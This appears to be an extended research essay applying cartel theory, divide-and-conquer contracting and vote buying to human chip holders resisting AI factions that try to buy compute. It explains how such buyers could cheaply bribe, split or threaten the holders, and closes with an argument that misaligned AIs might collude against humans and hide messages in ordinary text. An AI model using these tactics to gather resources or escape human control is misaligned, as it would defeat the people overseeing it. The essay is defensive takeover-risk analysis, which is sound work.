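For a faction exactly as patient as the firm, the guarantee is not a cheap option. At a δ of 0.9, paying 5 a year from next year onwards has a present value of 45, slightly more than the single payment that would have been enough. But a faction that badly needs chips this year may care much less about money later. With a δ of 0.5, it would count the cost of the same guarantee as only 5. (If its δ is low because it expects to be destroyed, the firm should be just as doubtful about ever being paid.)

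Faction A may not have to pay. It owes the firm money only if the other holders carry out the punishment, and the guarantee gives them less reason to punish. Punishing would still cost each of them 5 a year but would no longer hurt the defector.

A guarantee requires the firm to trust faction A more than a single payment does. Faction A can make a single payment before the firm does anything, but a guarantee is a promise to keep paying for years after the firm has given up its bargaining power. The chip design in faction A's letter partly solves this problem, because the firm would receive it at the start and would keep earning money from it after the front had collapsed. The guarantee is also harder to give when the front exists to prevent a disaster, because p then includes the disaster and faction A would have to persuade the firm that the firm alone would be safe.

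The closest work in cartel theory studies limits on how much a punished firm can lose. Billette de Villemeur, Flochel and Versaevel (2012) prove in *Optimal Collusion with Limited Liability* that such a limit can raise the discount factor a cartel needs to sustain collusion. The cartel can punish for longer, but except in special cases this only partly makes up for the milder punishment, because firms give less weight to later losses.

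Quebec's provincial government set a minimum price for petrol after a severe price war. An empirical study found that price wars then became milder but lasted longer, and that average margins hardly changed. Retailers seem to have made up for the floor fairly well by prolonging price wars. But the floor protected every retailer, and a price war could still hurt them. A guarantee from faction A would protect only the defector, and if w were 10, the defector would lose nothing however long the punishment lasted.

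### When temptation is greatest

So far the payoffs have been the same every year. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984) lets demand vary. The gain from cheating depends on current demand, while the punishment depends on future demand. When demand is unusually high, the gain rises and the punishment stays the same, so cartels are hardest to sustain in a boom.

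Suppose a crisis between the factions makes chips four times as valuable for one year. In that year the chip firm earns 40 by holding and 60 by cheating. Cheating gains it 20 instead of the usual 5, but the future loss is still worth 45 at a δ of 0.9 because demand returns to normal after the year. The largest b it resists therefore falls from 40 to 25. If chips became ten times as valuable, cheating would gain it 50, which is more than the future loss, so it would cheat without being offered anything extra.

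An urgent contest would probably also raise b. A faction that expects to lose unless it gets more chips this year has a strong reason to offer a lot for them, so its best offer would come in the year when the firm was already most tempted to break ranks.

This depends on the boom being temporary. Rotemberg and Saloner assume that high demand in one period does not make it any more likely in the next. If holders expected the factions' demand to keep growing, they would also have more to lose if the agreement collapsed. A boom is also less tempting to a firm that cannot expand. Their clearest results are for firms that can serve the whole market at a constant cost, but a chip firm with full factories could supply faction A only by cutting supplies to its other customers.

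In their model, the cartel survives a boom by lowering its price, so that members gain less by undercutting it. A front bargaining over money could do the same. But if the front wants to stop a faction from winning, it would be relaxing its terms just when extra chips would help that faction most.

The evidence from real industries is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner point to price wars among American railways in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s, both when demand was high, and to cement prices, which tended to fall in booms. Economists had generally believed that price wars came in recessions. A study of US manufacturing, *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions, although prices moved more against the business cycle in industries with high margins, as the model predicts.

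A large buyer may be able to create a boom of its own. *A dynamic theory of countervailing power* (Snyder, 1996) models a buyer that saves up unfilled orders until there are so many that the sellers have to agree on a low price to stop one another from undercutting. If the buyer loses little enough by waiting, the sellers cannot sustain the full cartel profit even when their discount factors are close to 1. A faction in an urgent contest could not wait, but it might get a similar effect by offering several years of orders in one contract. The firm that won the contract would gain several years' business at once, and the other holders would have less left to take away from it later.

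### Does a wider margin help?

Strictly speaking, the no-cheating condition is either met or not. If the threshold is 0.5, a firm with a δ of 0.51 should keep to the agreement just as reliably as a firm with a δ of 0.99. However, economists often treat a lower threshold as a sign of a more stable cartel. Bruttel (2009) tested that assumption in the laboratory in *The critical discount factor as a measure for cartel stability?*

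The subjects, 82 business and economics students, played in fixed pairs for 50 rounds. Each student ran a firm and set its price from 0 to 10, and the two took turns changing their prices. If both charged 5, each earned 25 points a round. A student who cut the price to 4 immediately earned 48 points but could expect the other to retaliate.

In one version, the firm with the higher price earned nothing, and the threshold was 0.58. In the other, that firm received a small payment. This softened the retaliation against a defector, reducing the expected cost of cheating from 27 points to 10 and raising the threshold to 0.78. Because the students received all their money at the end, Bruttel took their actual δ to be 1. That is above both thresholds, so in theory nobody should have cheated in either version.

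Students cheated under both thresholds, but more often under the higher one. Over the first 33 rounds, someone broke an established spell of cooperation an average of 0.68 times with the lower threshold and 1.50 times with the higher one (p = 0.008). Spells lasted an average of 11.5 rounds with the lower threshold and 8.7 with the higher one, but this difference was not statistically significant.

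The main result also depends on which breaches and rounds are counted. When Bruttel included breaches that followed only a brief attempt at cooperation, the averages were 3.37 and 4.14, and the difference was much weaker (p = 0.099). Over all 50 rounds it was not significant. Bruttel concentrated on the first 33 because the students knew when the game would end and many said they had become bored between rounds 25 and 40. Pairs with the higher threshold also returned to cooperation sooner after a price war, which gave them more chances to cheat again. The experiment gives some support to the idea that a front needs a margin of safety, but holders cannot learn from it how large the margin should be.

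### Cooperation is possible, but so is collapse

The main objection to relying on the no-cheating condition is that repeated games have many equilibria. If every member expects all the others to cheat every year, cheating every year is the best response, no matter how high δ is. Fudenberg and Maskin's folk theorem shows that, with sufficiently patient players and under mild technical conditions, almost any outcome that gives each player more than its reservation value can be an equilibrium. Mariuzzo complains that the theory "produces too many predictions". Meeting the condition therefore makes it possible, but not necessarily likely, that a front will hold.

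*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combines data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each person played several games, and after every round there was a fixed chance, δ, that the game would continue. In the first round of the seventh game, 14% of players cooperated when δ was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium, and 49% cooperated when it was high enough. About half of the players therefore defected even when cooperation could be an equilibrium, and cooperation rates varied widely among those games.

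Much of the variation came from the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone, which does not appear in the condition. Suppose the front has only two members, and a member who holds while the other cheats earns 0 that year. If the chip firm is certain its partner will hold until someone cheats, it turns down any b up to 40, as before. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that its partner will cheat from the start, holding is worth 72.5 on average and cheating is worth 55 plus b, so it accepts any b above 17.5.

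Faction A can therefore get much the same result by spreading doubt as by spending more. At a b of 30, the firm stays only if it is at least 78% sure its partner will stay. The repeated game is now a stag hunt, so members need confidence in one another as well as patience. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates of cooperation only where cooperating was still the better choice even for players who seriously doubted their partners.

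People also had to play several times before they responded strongly to the chance of another round. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising that chance from about 10% to about 90% would increase cooperation from 49% to 62% in people's first game, and from 20% to 81% by their fifteenth. Firms and governments have long experience of dealing with one another, but none of bargaining together against AI factions, and they might not get as many attempts as these players did.

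## How one outside buyer can split a group cheaply

A chip firm that gets a private letter from faction A compares the payment offered with the income it would lose if the front collapsed. If faction A writes to all five holders at once, each also has to consider whether the other four will accept. Every separate deal weakens the front and makes staying in it worth less to the remaining holders, so faction A can pay the next one less.

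Economists call this problem contracting with externalities. An externality is a deal's effect on someone who took no part in it. In a divide-and-conquer offer, the buyer uses these effects to get members to accept one after another, by offering them unequal or conditional terms.

### Five offers, each lower than the last

Suppose a holder is free until it signs with faction A, and each free holder earns twice the number of holders still free. When all five are free, each earns 10, for a total of 50. The last free holder earns only 2. A holder that signs gives up this income and gets whatever faction A offered it.

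Faction A publishes offers of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, each with a penny added to break ties. The first holder can never earn more than 10 by staying free, so it signs whatever it expects the others to do. The second holder can predict this, so it knows that at most four holders will stay free. Staying free would then earn it at most 8, so it signs too. By the same reasoning, the third signs for 6, the fourth for 4 and the fifth for 2. Faction A has paid just over 30 in total, although staying free together was worth 50 to the holders, and no holder could have done better by changing only its own decision.

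Faction A may not need to pay 30. If each holder expects the other four to sign, it expects to earn 2 by refusing, so an offer of 2 apiece is enough and the total falls to 10. This plan is riskier because equal offers put the holders in a stag hunt, and if they expect one another to refuse, they will turn down 2 and keep their 10. The unequal offers avoid this risk because they leave the holders nothing to coordinate on.

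The general model comes from economist Ilya Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1999), which assumes that when several outcomes are possible, the buyer gets the one it prefers. In the example, the buyer therefore pays 10. Segal's *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (2003) examines what happens when the buyer cannot steer the agents this way or has to offer them all the same contract. A faction that wanted to be certain of success would pay the 30.

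A larger group is cheaper to split, relative to what its freedom is worth. With N holders, the certain price is N(N + 1) and their freedom is worth 2N², so Faction A pays 60% of that value when there are five holders, 55% when there are ten, and just over half when there are a hundred. If the holders all expect one another to sign, it pays 20% with five holders and 1% with a hundred.

Segal shows that when offers are public, the buyer's profit equals the total gain of everyone involved minus what the agents could get by refusing. The buyer can therefore profit by making refusal worse, even if it creates nothing of value. When signing hurts those who stay out, as it does here, the buyer tends to sign more contracts than is best for the whole group. Suppose faction A pays 30 for five contracts that are worth 35 to it. A gains 5, and the holders lose 20 even after being paid. The deal goes ahead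 although it leaves the six parties 15 worse off in total.

The buyer can also save money by choosing whom to pay most. Suppose one holder earns only 1 for each free holder, another earns 3, and the other three earn 2 as before. Faction A pays 26 if it makes its first and most generous offer to the holder that earns 1 and its last offer to the one that earns 3. It pays 34 in the opposite order. *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan 2025) derives the best order for a wide class of such problems. In networks of this kind, the buyer starts with agents that gain little from the others but matter a lot to them. The first member a front loses might therefore be one who never had much reason to belong and whose departure does a lot of damage.

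### Exclusive contracts and lawsuits

Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley applied the same idea to business in 1991. In their model, an established seller fears a cheaper rival that will enter the market only if enough buyers are free to deal with it, so the seller pays buyers to sign exclusive contracts. Suppose there are three buyers, the rival needs two of them, and each buyer would save 10 if the rival entered. The established seller earns 8 from each buyer if it keeps the rival out and nothing otherwise. It can pay two buyers 10 each and keep 4 of the 24 it earns from all three. Together the buyers lose 30 in savings and receive 20, all of which goes to the two who signed.

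Lawsuits work similarly when plaintiffs share the cost of a trial. *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement* (Che and Spier, 2007) studies one defendant facing several plaintiffs. Suppose two plaintiffs would win 50 each, and a trial would cost their side 40 whether one or both took part. Each would net 30 from a joint trial but only 10 from a trial alone. The defendant offers 30 to one plaintiff, who accepts because a joint trial would bring no more. The other now faces a trial alone and accepts 10. The defendant pays 40 in total to settle claims that were jointly worth 60.

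If three plaintiffs share the same damages of 100, the defendant pays about 33. As the number of plaintiffs grows, the payment falls towards 23.

The plaintiffs can do even worse if the defendant approaches them in turn. Each of three plaintiffs would win only 33 in court, so none would sue alone at a cost of 40. The first plaintiff knows that if she refuses to settle, the defendant will settle with the other two and leave her with a case not worth bringing. She therefore settles for nothing, and so do the others. Che and Spier find that the plaintiffs also get nothing in this situation if they make the offers themselves, because each undercuts the rest to avoid being left out.

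Faction A could try the same approach with the five holders. If they earn nothing until it has visited them all, and it would go on to buy out the other four after a refusal, the first holder can expect to be left alone with 2 if it refuses. Faction A can then buy out all five for 2 each, even if none of them is unduly pessimistic. But if Faction A needs all five contracts, it would stop buying after a single refusal. The first holder could then keep 10 by refusing, the second 8, and so on, so Faction A would again have to pay 30 in total. A front of complementary suppliers is therefore harder to buy out one by one than a front of substitutes.

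### A promise that costs almost nothing

So far each offer has depended only on what its recipient does. Offers that also depend on the other members' choices can be far cheaper. Ernesto Dal Bó showed this in *Bribing Voters* (2004) for a committee that votes by majority. His example is a property developer who wants three neighbours to accept a terrible price for a green they own together.

Suppose the front holds as long as at least three of its five members refuse faction A's offer. Each member then gets 10, including any that accepted. If three or more accept, the front collapses and its members get nothing from it. Faction A promises 11 to any member whose acceptance is pivotal, meaning the front would have held if that member had refused. It promises a penny to every other member that accepts. The table shows what one member receives, including any payment from faction A.

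| Number of other members that accept | The member refuses | The member accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 10 | 10.01 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 or 4 | 0 | 0.01 |

The front holds in the first row and collapses in the last whatever the member does, so in both cases accepting gains the member a penny. In the middle row the member's choice decides whether the front holds, and faction A pays the member more than it loses from the collapse. Accepting is better in every row, so all five accept. Nobody's acceptance was pivotal, since the other four would have accepted anyway, so faction A owes five pennies, while the members have lost 50.

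Promises to refuse don't solve this problem, because each member still does better by accepting, even if it believes the others' promises. The number of members doesn't matter either, as long as faction A can succeed without winning all of them. If faction A needs every member, each acceptance is pivotal and it has to pay the full 50.

The price also rises if faction A can make only simple offers. To make acceptance the better choice for three members whatever the others do, it has to pay them about 10 each, or 30 in all. This standard is demanding, and a buyer may succeed with less. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019) finds that the cheapest way to guarantee a result is to offer small bribes publicly to a large majority. Each member accepts because it expects the proposal to pass regardless of its vote. In the paper's model, larger committees and open voting make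 this cheaper, while stricter majority requirements and differences among members make it more expensive.

Dal Bó suggests that promises like these may help explain why some interest groups get political favours worth far more than they spend. He cites American data in which the benefits were around 10,000 times the spending, but such a ratio does not show what anyone promised the politicians.

### When the holders can coordinate

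Real holders might meet, compare offers and refuse together. Genicot and Ray (2003) allow for this in *Contracts and Externalities* by ruling out coordination failure, and ask how an unwelcome buyer would then proceed. As in the five-holder example, an agent without a contract does better when more of the others also have none.

If the buyer can approach each agent only once, there is a single equilibrium, with two phases. The buyer first makes simultaneous offers to some of the agents, on good but unequal terms. Paying these agents well lets it then approach the rest one at a time with much lower offers, close to the least that a free agent could ever earn.

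If the buyer can approach the same agents repeatedly, there are many equilibria. In some, the agents hold out for a while, but they must eventually give in. The longest possible delay grows without limit as the agents become more patient and their discount factor approaches 1. Even then, their average payoff over time stays below what they would earn if all remained free, and the gap does not shrink to zero. In the five-holder example, they would average less than 10.

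Patience helped the chip firm much more when faction A offered it a single payment than when A offered it a guaranteed income, because a patient firm had more to fear from the others' punishment. In Genicot and Ray's model, the number of free agents affects only those without a contract, so a holder that has signed is more like the chip firm with a guaranteed income, which the others could no longer punish.

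### Secret offers

The offers of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 work because everyone can see them. The last holder accepts 2 only because it knows that the others have good reasons to sign. If faction A made the offers in private, it would be tempted to offer less. A first holder that expects the other four to sign would accept 2, so faction A has no reason to pay it 10. The other holders can work this out, so they have no reason to believe that anyone received the offer of 10, on which the other offers depend.

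Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, show that divide-and-conquer offers cannot arise in equilibrium when offers are private and agents hold passive beliefs. This means that an agent who gets an unexpected offer still assumes the others received the offers it expected them to get. The finding applies to labour relations and settlement negotiations, among other settings.

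Secrecy only partly protects the holders. If each expects the rest to sign, faction A can win them all with private offers of 2. If each expects the rest to refuse, A has to offer each of them 10, and it will give up unless the contracts are worth more than 50 to it. Secrecy prevents A from using the stepped series of offers that would have moved the holders from expecting refusal to expecting the rest to sign.

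Faction A could avoid the difficulty by publishing its offers. Segal shows that a buyer never does better with private offers than with public ones, provided it gets its preferred outcome in the public case. Dal Bó's promise, by contrast, works in private, because a member that gains by accepting whatever the others do does not need to know what they were offered. Faction A would still have to convince each member that it could tell whether that member's acceptance had been pivotal.

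### What the holders can do for one another

Posner and colleagues classify divide-and-conquer tactics by the game that the targets are playing, a distinction that matters in the five-holder example. If faction A offers everyone 2, the holders need to reassure one another to hold out, so faction A gains by jamming their messages. If it makes the unequal offers, they sign however well they can communicate, so it doesn't need to jam their messages. Faction A can also lower the bribes by threatening penalties. If it can inflict a loss of 1 on every holder that refuses, perhaps by a cyberattack, the unequal offers fall to 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, or 25 in total.

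Targets can defend themselves more effectively by paying one another than by talking. Che and Spier prove that plaintiffs recover the full joint value of their claims if they can pay one another after seeing the defendant's offers. In their two-plaintiff example, the defendant then pays 60 instead of 40. The five holders are in an even better position. When faction A offers 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, they would all get 10 by refusing together. Only the first holder is offered more than that, and only by a penny. The other four could pay the first a few pennies to stay, as long as the agreement bound all five.

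Agreements of this kind also work against Dal Bó's promise. Suppose the members agree in advance that anyone who accepts must pay 2 to those who refuse. A pivotal member who accepts now keeps 9 instead of 11, while one who refuses gets at least 10. Refusing becomes better in every case, so faction A has to promise more. Dal Bó finds that members can raise the price as far as they like in this way, but only if they have enough money and a way to enforce the payments. He sees political parties as one way for legislators to enforce such deals.

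Che and Spier give two other remedies. The plaintiffs can commit to settle only if all of them agree, so that whoever gets the worst offer can veto the settlement. Or they can commit to refuse any offer that treats them unequally. Either commitment restores the full payment of 60 when the defendant makes its offers simultaneously. But refusing unequal offers does not help if the defendant approaches the plaintiffs in turn and can raise its offer after a refusal, because the first plaintiff still fears being left alone.

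A veto is also harder to apply to chips than to a settlement. Three chip firms can agree that none will sell unless all consent, but if one firm breaks the agreement, the buyer still has that firm's chips, whereas in Dal Bó's committee a decision without enough votes does not take effect.

A secret ballot makes a committee more expensive to buy because the outsider cannot reward individual votes. In Dal Bó's three-person example, the price rises from almost nothing to the full compensation of two members. Holders could use a secret ballot to set the front's policy, but faction A would still know which firms had delivered chips to it. Personal accountability may be more useful. If every member that accepts suffers a loss of 3 in reputation or conscience, whether or not the front holds, a penny is no longer enough. Faction A has to compensate at least four members to avoid making anyone pivotal,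 which costs it about 12.

Even a perfectly united group will sell at some price, and transfers only ensure that faction A has to pay that price. If the contracts are worth 60 to faction A and freedom is worth 50 to the holders, they will all gain by selling. That is a good result for a front bargaining over money. But Segal cautions that efficiency among the contracting parties has no moral weight when the deal affects people outside it, as a sale that led to a disaster would.

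### Laboratory tests

In *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) tested the theory of exclusive contracts. One subject played the established seller and others played buyers, who decided whether to sign an exclusive contract. In some versions the seller had to make every buyer the same offer, and in others it could make one buyer a better offer. The experimenters also varied whether the buyers could talk to each other.

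When the seller had to treat the buyers alike, communication among the buyers made exclusion less likely and led the seller to make more generous offers. Landeo and Spier note that this version resembles a stag hunt, in which reassurance should help. When the seller could discriminate, communication led it to make divide-and-conquer offers instead. Among buyers who could communicate, exclusion was more likely if the seller could discriminate. If the members of a united front can talk but cannot rule out unequal offers, their talking may therefore prompt the divide-and-conquer offers that defeat the front.

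Landeo and Spier also found in the 2008 working paper that secret offers reduced the seller's power to exclude profitably, which fits the theory of private offers. Exclusion was significantly more common when the seller chose the buyers' payoffs than when the experimenters fixed them. This second result makes the high rates of cooperation in Skyrms's stag hunt experiments less reassuring, because holders would face an opponent that helps set the payoffs.

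In *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2012), Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui studied a leader who favours one subject at the expense of another. Their model case is a ruler like Mobutu of the Congo, who in some accounts stayed in power by such tactics. In their setup, a leader faces two responders and can take 6 from one of them, the victim. Half of this is destroyed, the leader keeps 2, and the other responder, the beneficiary, gets 1. The attempt fails only if both responders challenge it, and a challenge costs them something even if it succeeds. A beneficiary who cares only about money will therefore never challenge, and a victim who knows this won't either.

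Leaders made these attempts less often when the game was repeated, but still at least half the time. Over many rounds, the responders could reward and punish each other, as cartel members do, but the leader could also reward and punish them. Leaders tended to target beneficiaries who had challenged them before. A beneficiary who stood up for the victim therefore risked becoming the next victim, with no assurance that the other responder would stand up for them in return.

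Cason and Mui then shuffled the responders' labels every round, so the leader could no longer tell who had resisted. Beneficiaries became significantly more likely to challenge, and joint resistance became more frequent. This suggests that a front should hide from faction A which members argued for refusing, though it can hardly hide which members refused to sell.

Communication also helped, in line with Cason and Mui's model. When responders could privately signal whether they intended to challenge, leaders divided them much less often, even in repeated games. The beneficiary's signal mattered most. Repetition without communication was no better at preventing division than communication in a game played once.

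Richer conversation had a larger effect. *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015) found that joint resistance succeeded 15% of the time with a more restrictive form of communication and 58% of the time when people could write freely. Even then, leaders got their way in about two-fifths of cases.

Firms and governments decide as groups. When Cason and Mui repeated the experiment with a group in place of each individual, they found the same rates of resistance and of attempts to divide, and communication again helped. But the beneficiary in these games gains only 1, while faction A could offer a chip firm several years' profits.

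### What the theorems assume about the buyer and its targets

In theory, a beneficiary who challenges the leader in a game played once is making a mistake. Cason and Mui explain such challenges by social preferences, meaning that some people will give up money to stop conduct they disapprove of. The theorems mostly leave such people out. Suppose that each of the five members in the pivotal example has an independent 10% chance of refusing on principle. Faction A still breaks the front 99% of the time, but when exactly three members accept, each is pivotal and the faction owes 33 in total. This raises its expected payment from a few pennies to about 2.4. If the chance of refusal is 50%, the faction succeeds only half the time and expects to pay about 10.3. Principled members therefore protect a front mainly when there are enough of them to change the result.

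The theorems also assume that the buyer can commit to its offers. Dal Bó justifies this by imagining a large company that deals with one legislature after another and wants a reputation for paying. An AI faction dealing with holders for the first time would have no such reputation, and it might not need their goodwill later. Holders' doubt that they will be paid is a strong defence against an offer of 10 that faction A must actually pay, because a holder that expects to be paid only half the time wants 20. Doubt is a weaker defence against a pivotal promise, because faction A can raise the promised sum from 11 to 22 at no extra cost, provided that everyone accepts and the payment never falls due. Raising the promise stops working once the sum is more than the holders believe faction A has, or if faction A cannot convince them that it will pay even the penny.

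Finally, all these models have a single buyer. Dal Bó notes that a buyer can no longer capture a committee for free when a second buyer can bid for it, although capture can remain cheap if entering the bidding has even a small cost.

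## What changes when several AI factions bid against each other

Suppose a batch of chips is worth 100 to faction A and 90 to faction B, and selling it costs the smaller chip firm 30. If A offers 50, B can offer 60, and the bidding goes on until B drops out at 90. The firm gets about 90 without joining a cartel. A cartel could get little more, because A will never pay more than 100.

This price depends on the scarcity of chips as well as the rivalry between factions. If five firms each had a batch to sell and each of the two factions wanted only one, three firms would be left with unsold chips and would undercut the others until the price fell to about 30. A front that refused to sell for less than 90 could sell two batches and share a profit of 120. Rivalry between factions therefore makes a cartel unnecessary for a firm without competitors, but it helps sellers much less when they outnumber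 the factions.

### Paying to stop a sale

A high price is bad for the front if it wants to keep chips away from the factions. Suppose a firm sells chips to faction A for 90, and the danger from a stronger A amounts to a loss of 30 for the firm and for each of ten other people. The firm gains 60, but the other ten lose 300 between them, so humans as a whole end up 240 worse off.

The ten have far more at stake than the firm, so they could pay it to refuse. Just over 60 would beat A's offer of 90, but A can still raise its offer to 100, so they need just over 70 to be safe. That is about 7 each to avoid a loss of 30.

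Each of them would rather let the others pay. If one person drops out, the other nine still gain by paying just under 8 each, and the one who left gets the same protection for nothing. People can keep dropping out until only three remain, paying about 23 each. If one of those three left, the protection would end, because the other two would not pay 35 each to avoid a loss of 30. A group of three is therefore stable in the cartel theorists' sense, but everyone wants to be one of the seven who pay nothing, and if eight people refuse to pay, the sale goes ahead.

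Spreading the harm across more people makes the problem worse. If the same loss of 300 fell on 300 people, at 1 each, about 70 of them would have to pay almost everything they stood to lose.

### Bidding for a decision

*Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) gives some grounds for optimism about such payments. In a menu auction, each interested party offers a payment for each possible decision, and owes only the payment for the one the decision-maker takes. The decision-maker picks the decision that brings in the most after its own costs. The paper's applications range from construction contracts to bribes for officials. In the chip example, the firm can sell to A, sell to B or keep the chips, and the ten people can offer money for the third option.

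Bernheim and Whinston concentrate on "truthful" equilibria, in which a party's offers for two decisions generally differ by as much as the decisions differ in value to it. The decision-maker then always chooses the decision with the highest total payoff for itself and all the bidders. Here, the firm keeps the chips and the ten pay it a total of 70. If one of them offered 6 instead of 7, the total would fall below A's best offer, the sale would go ahead, and that party would lose 30. Nobody gains by cutting an offer in these equilibria, even though the set-up resembles paying for a public good, where economists expect free riding.

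But the theory does not determine who pays. The ten can divide the 70 in any way that has nobody paying more than 30, so they may still disagree about the split. There are also worse equilibria. If nobody else offers anything, no one person has a reason to start, because stopping the sale alone would cost at least 60. Bidders who can talk to one another should be able to avoid this outcome, since three people could stop a sale at 90 by offering just over 20 each. But the total payoff counts only those who bid. If eight of the ten have no money or never hear about the sale, the other two cannot afford to stop it.

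A faction may also be able to offer something that is worth more to the firm than it costs the faction to provide. Bernheim and Whinston allow for this by giving more weight to parties that can reward the decision-maker at low cost. Suppose every 1 that faction A spends on designing chips is worth 4 to the firm. A's stake of 100 then counts as 400, or 370 after the firm's costs. That is more than the 300 at stake for the ten, so the sale goes ahead even if they offer everything they stand to lose.

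In the model, a holder that wants money cannot always rely on rivalry between bidders. With two bidders and no costs of its own, it earns the sum of what each bidder's favourite outcome is worth to that bidder, minus the highest combined value that any one outcome has for both. If the firm has a single batch of chips, which the factions value at 100 and 90, it earns 100 + 90 − 100 = 90. If it has two batches and each faction wants a different one, it earns 100 + 90 − 190 = 0.

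Bernheim and Whinston give the example of an object in two parts. One bidder values the whole at 8 and the other at 7, but the parts are worth 12 in total if each bidder takes the one it prefers. When both bid only for the whole, the seller can get 7. In the truthful equilibrium, where they also bid for the parts, the seller gets 3. Factions that want different things can therefore pay holders much less, even if they never discuss it.

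### Getting paid not to sell

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles. By one estimate, maintaining a working arsenal would cost more than $5 billion a year. The United States and Russia had no use for the weapons, but they feared that other countries would get them. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) reports that, in return for Ukraine giving them up, the United States provided $350 million in economic aid in 1994, $350 million towards dismantling the weapons and a further $200 million from President Clinton. Russia also cancelled Ukrainian debts, which the paper puts at around $900 million.

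In their model, a bidder cares both about getting the item and about which rival gets it otherwise. Suppose that each faction would lose 120 if the other obtained the chips. A would then pay up to 220 for the chips rather than let B have them, and B would pay up to 210, so an ordinary auction would bring the firm about 210. The firm can do better by selling to neither. It asks each faction for just under 120 and announces that if one refuses, the other will get the chips. Both pay, so the firm collects almost 240 and keeps its chips.

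A seller earns the most by not selling when a sale to any bidder would harm the other bidders by more than the item is worth to the buyer. Here the harm is 120 and the chips are worth at most 100. If the harm were 40, the firm would earn the most by selling to A for about 140.

The firm could use the same threat on the ten people who would each lose 30. If it said it would sell unless all ten paid, none of them could rely on the others to pay. This would solve the free-rider problem, but each person would pay the firm almost 30 to avoid a loss of 30, leaving the ten nearly as badly off as if the sale had gone ahead.

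The threat works only if each of the two factions and ten people believes that a single refusal would make the firm give up most of the roughly 540 it would otherwise collect. Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can commit to this. The seller must also be able to promise not to sell later. Ukraine could do that by dismantling its missiles, but a chip firm will have another batch next month and can ask for money again.

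If five firms can supply A, B gains little by paying one of them to refuse. Only a front that speaks for all five can promise B that nobody will sell to A. But each firm is tempted to break away, because five firms sharing 240 get 48 each, while one that threatened to sell its chips to B could ask A for as much as 220.

The seller's calculations become less reliable when bidders know things it does not. In another version of the model, only each bidder knows how much harm it would do to others if it won. The harm does not affect what the bidder is willing to pay, so the seller can allow only for the average harm and may sell to an unusually dangerous buyer. In an example with two bidders whose values lie between 0 and 1, the fear of harm leads the seller to raise its minimum price from 0.5 to 0.75. The higher price makes a sale less likely but does not screen out the more dangerous bidder.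 Holders would face this problem if the factions understood their own plans much better than any human did.

Jehiel and colleagues also assume that the item goes to a single buyer. But chips come in large numbers, so a firm interested only in profit might supply both sides. *War profiteering* (Vesperoni, 2014) models an arms dealer who can sell to both sides. Doing so is the dealer's best choice whenever the two sides' shares of the disputed resources add up to the whole, though not in every case. The paper also discusses several historical conflicts in which both sides bought weapons from the same supplier. A front that wanted to keep both factions weak would need to stop this kind of trade.

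### Buying votes when a rival can respond

When a front acts by majority vote, a single buyer may win the vote very cheaply by promising to pay only pivotal members. A second faction makes that much harder. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) studies two vote buyers who move in turn, where the second always gets a last chance to break up the first one's majority.

Suppose the five holders vote on whether to sell to faction A. They do not mind either way, but blocking the sale is worth 30 to faction B. If A pays three members, B needs to win back only one of them, so A has to pay each of the three at least 30. If A pays more members, B has to win back more of them, so A can pay each one less.

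| Members that A pays | Members that B must win back | A pays each | A pays in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 30 | 90 |
| 4 | 2 | 15 | 60 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 50 |

A's cheapest option is to buy the whole front, although three votes would be enough to win. If the sale is worth less than 50 to A, it will not try, and the front will hold because A has a rival, even though the rival pays no one. Loyal members raise the price further. If each member valued the harm to their reputation or conscience from voting for the sale at 10, A would have to spend at least 100.

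B protects the front only because it does not want A to have the chips. If the next vote were about selling to B, their roles would reverse. The protection is also weaker if members can ship chips without the front's approval, because A then needs only one willing firm, while B has to outbid A at every firm that could supply enough chips.

Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, found an error in Groseclose and Snyder's original condition for when a buyer would stop at a bare majority. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, accepted the correction and showed that their condition holds if the winning buyer does not bribe every member of its coalition. The error does not affect their main finding that a large majority can be cheaper to buy than a bare one.

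The first laboratory test of the model, *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (2019) by Fehrler and Schneider, supported that finding. Participants playing lobbyists bought supermajorities, and they mostly responded as predicted when the value of winning or the legislators' preferences changed. The model's predictions were less accurate when both lobbyists moved at once. Factions competing in secret might be closer to that case, because neither would know whether it was making the last offer.

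### Would the factions compete at all?

These results all assume that A and B bid against each other. If they agreed that only A would bid for the chips, A could offer the firm little more than 30 and share the saving of almost 60 with B. The ten people would be no better able to prevent the sale, because A would still bid up to 100 if they tried.

Bidders who collude also form a cartel, which has some of the same weaknesses. In the model of Jehiel and colleagues, the bidders would all gain by boycotting the seller, but if the others stay away, any one of them can do very slightly better by buying the item for just under what it is worth to that bidder. If bidders can pay one another, they can nearly always find an agreement that leaves them better off. But a seller that anticipates a particular agreement can design a sale that tempts some of the bidders in it to break it.

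Thane Ruthenis, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, expects misaligned AIs to ally against humans even if they are hostile to one another. One argument for this view is that very capable AIs might reason so similarly that each could predict what the others would do and cooperate without communicating. They might also read one another's code, agree to build a successor that gives weight to all their goals, or hide messages to one another in ordinary text.

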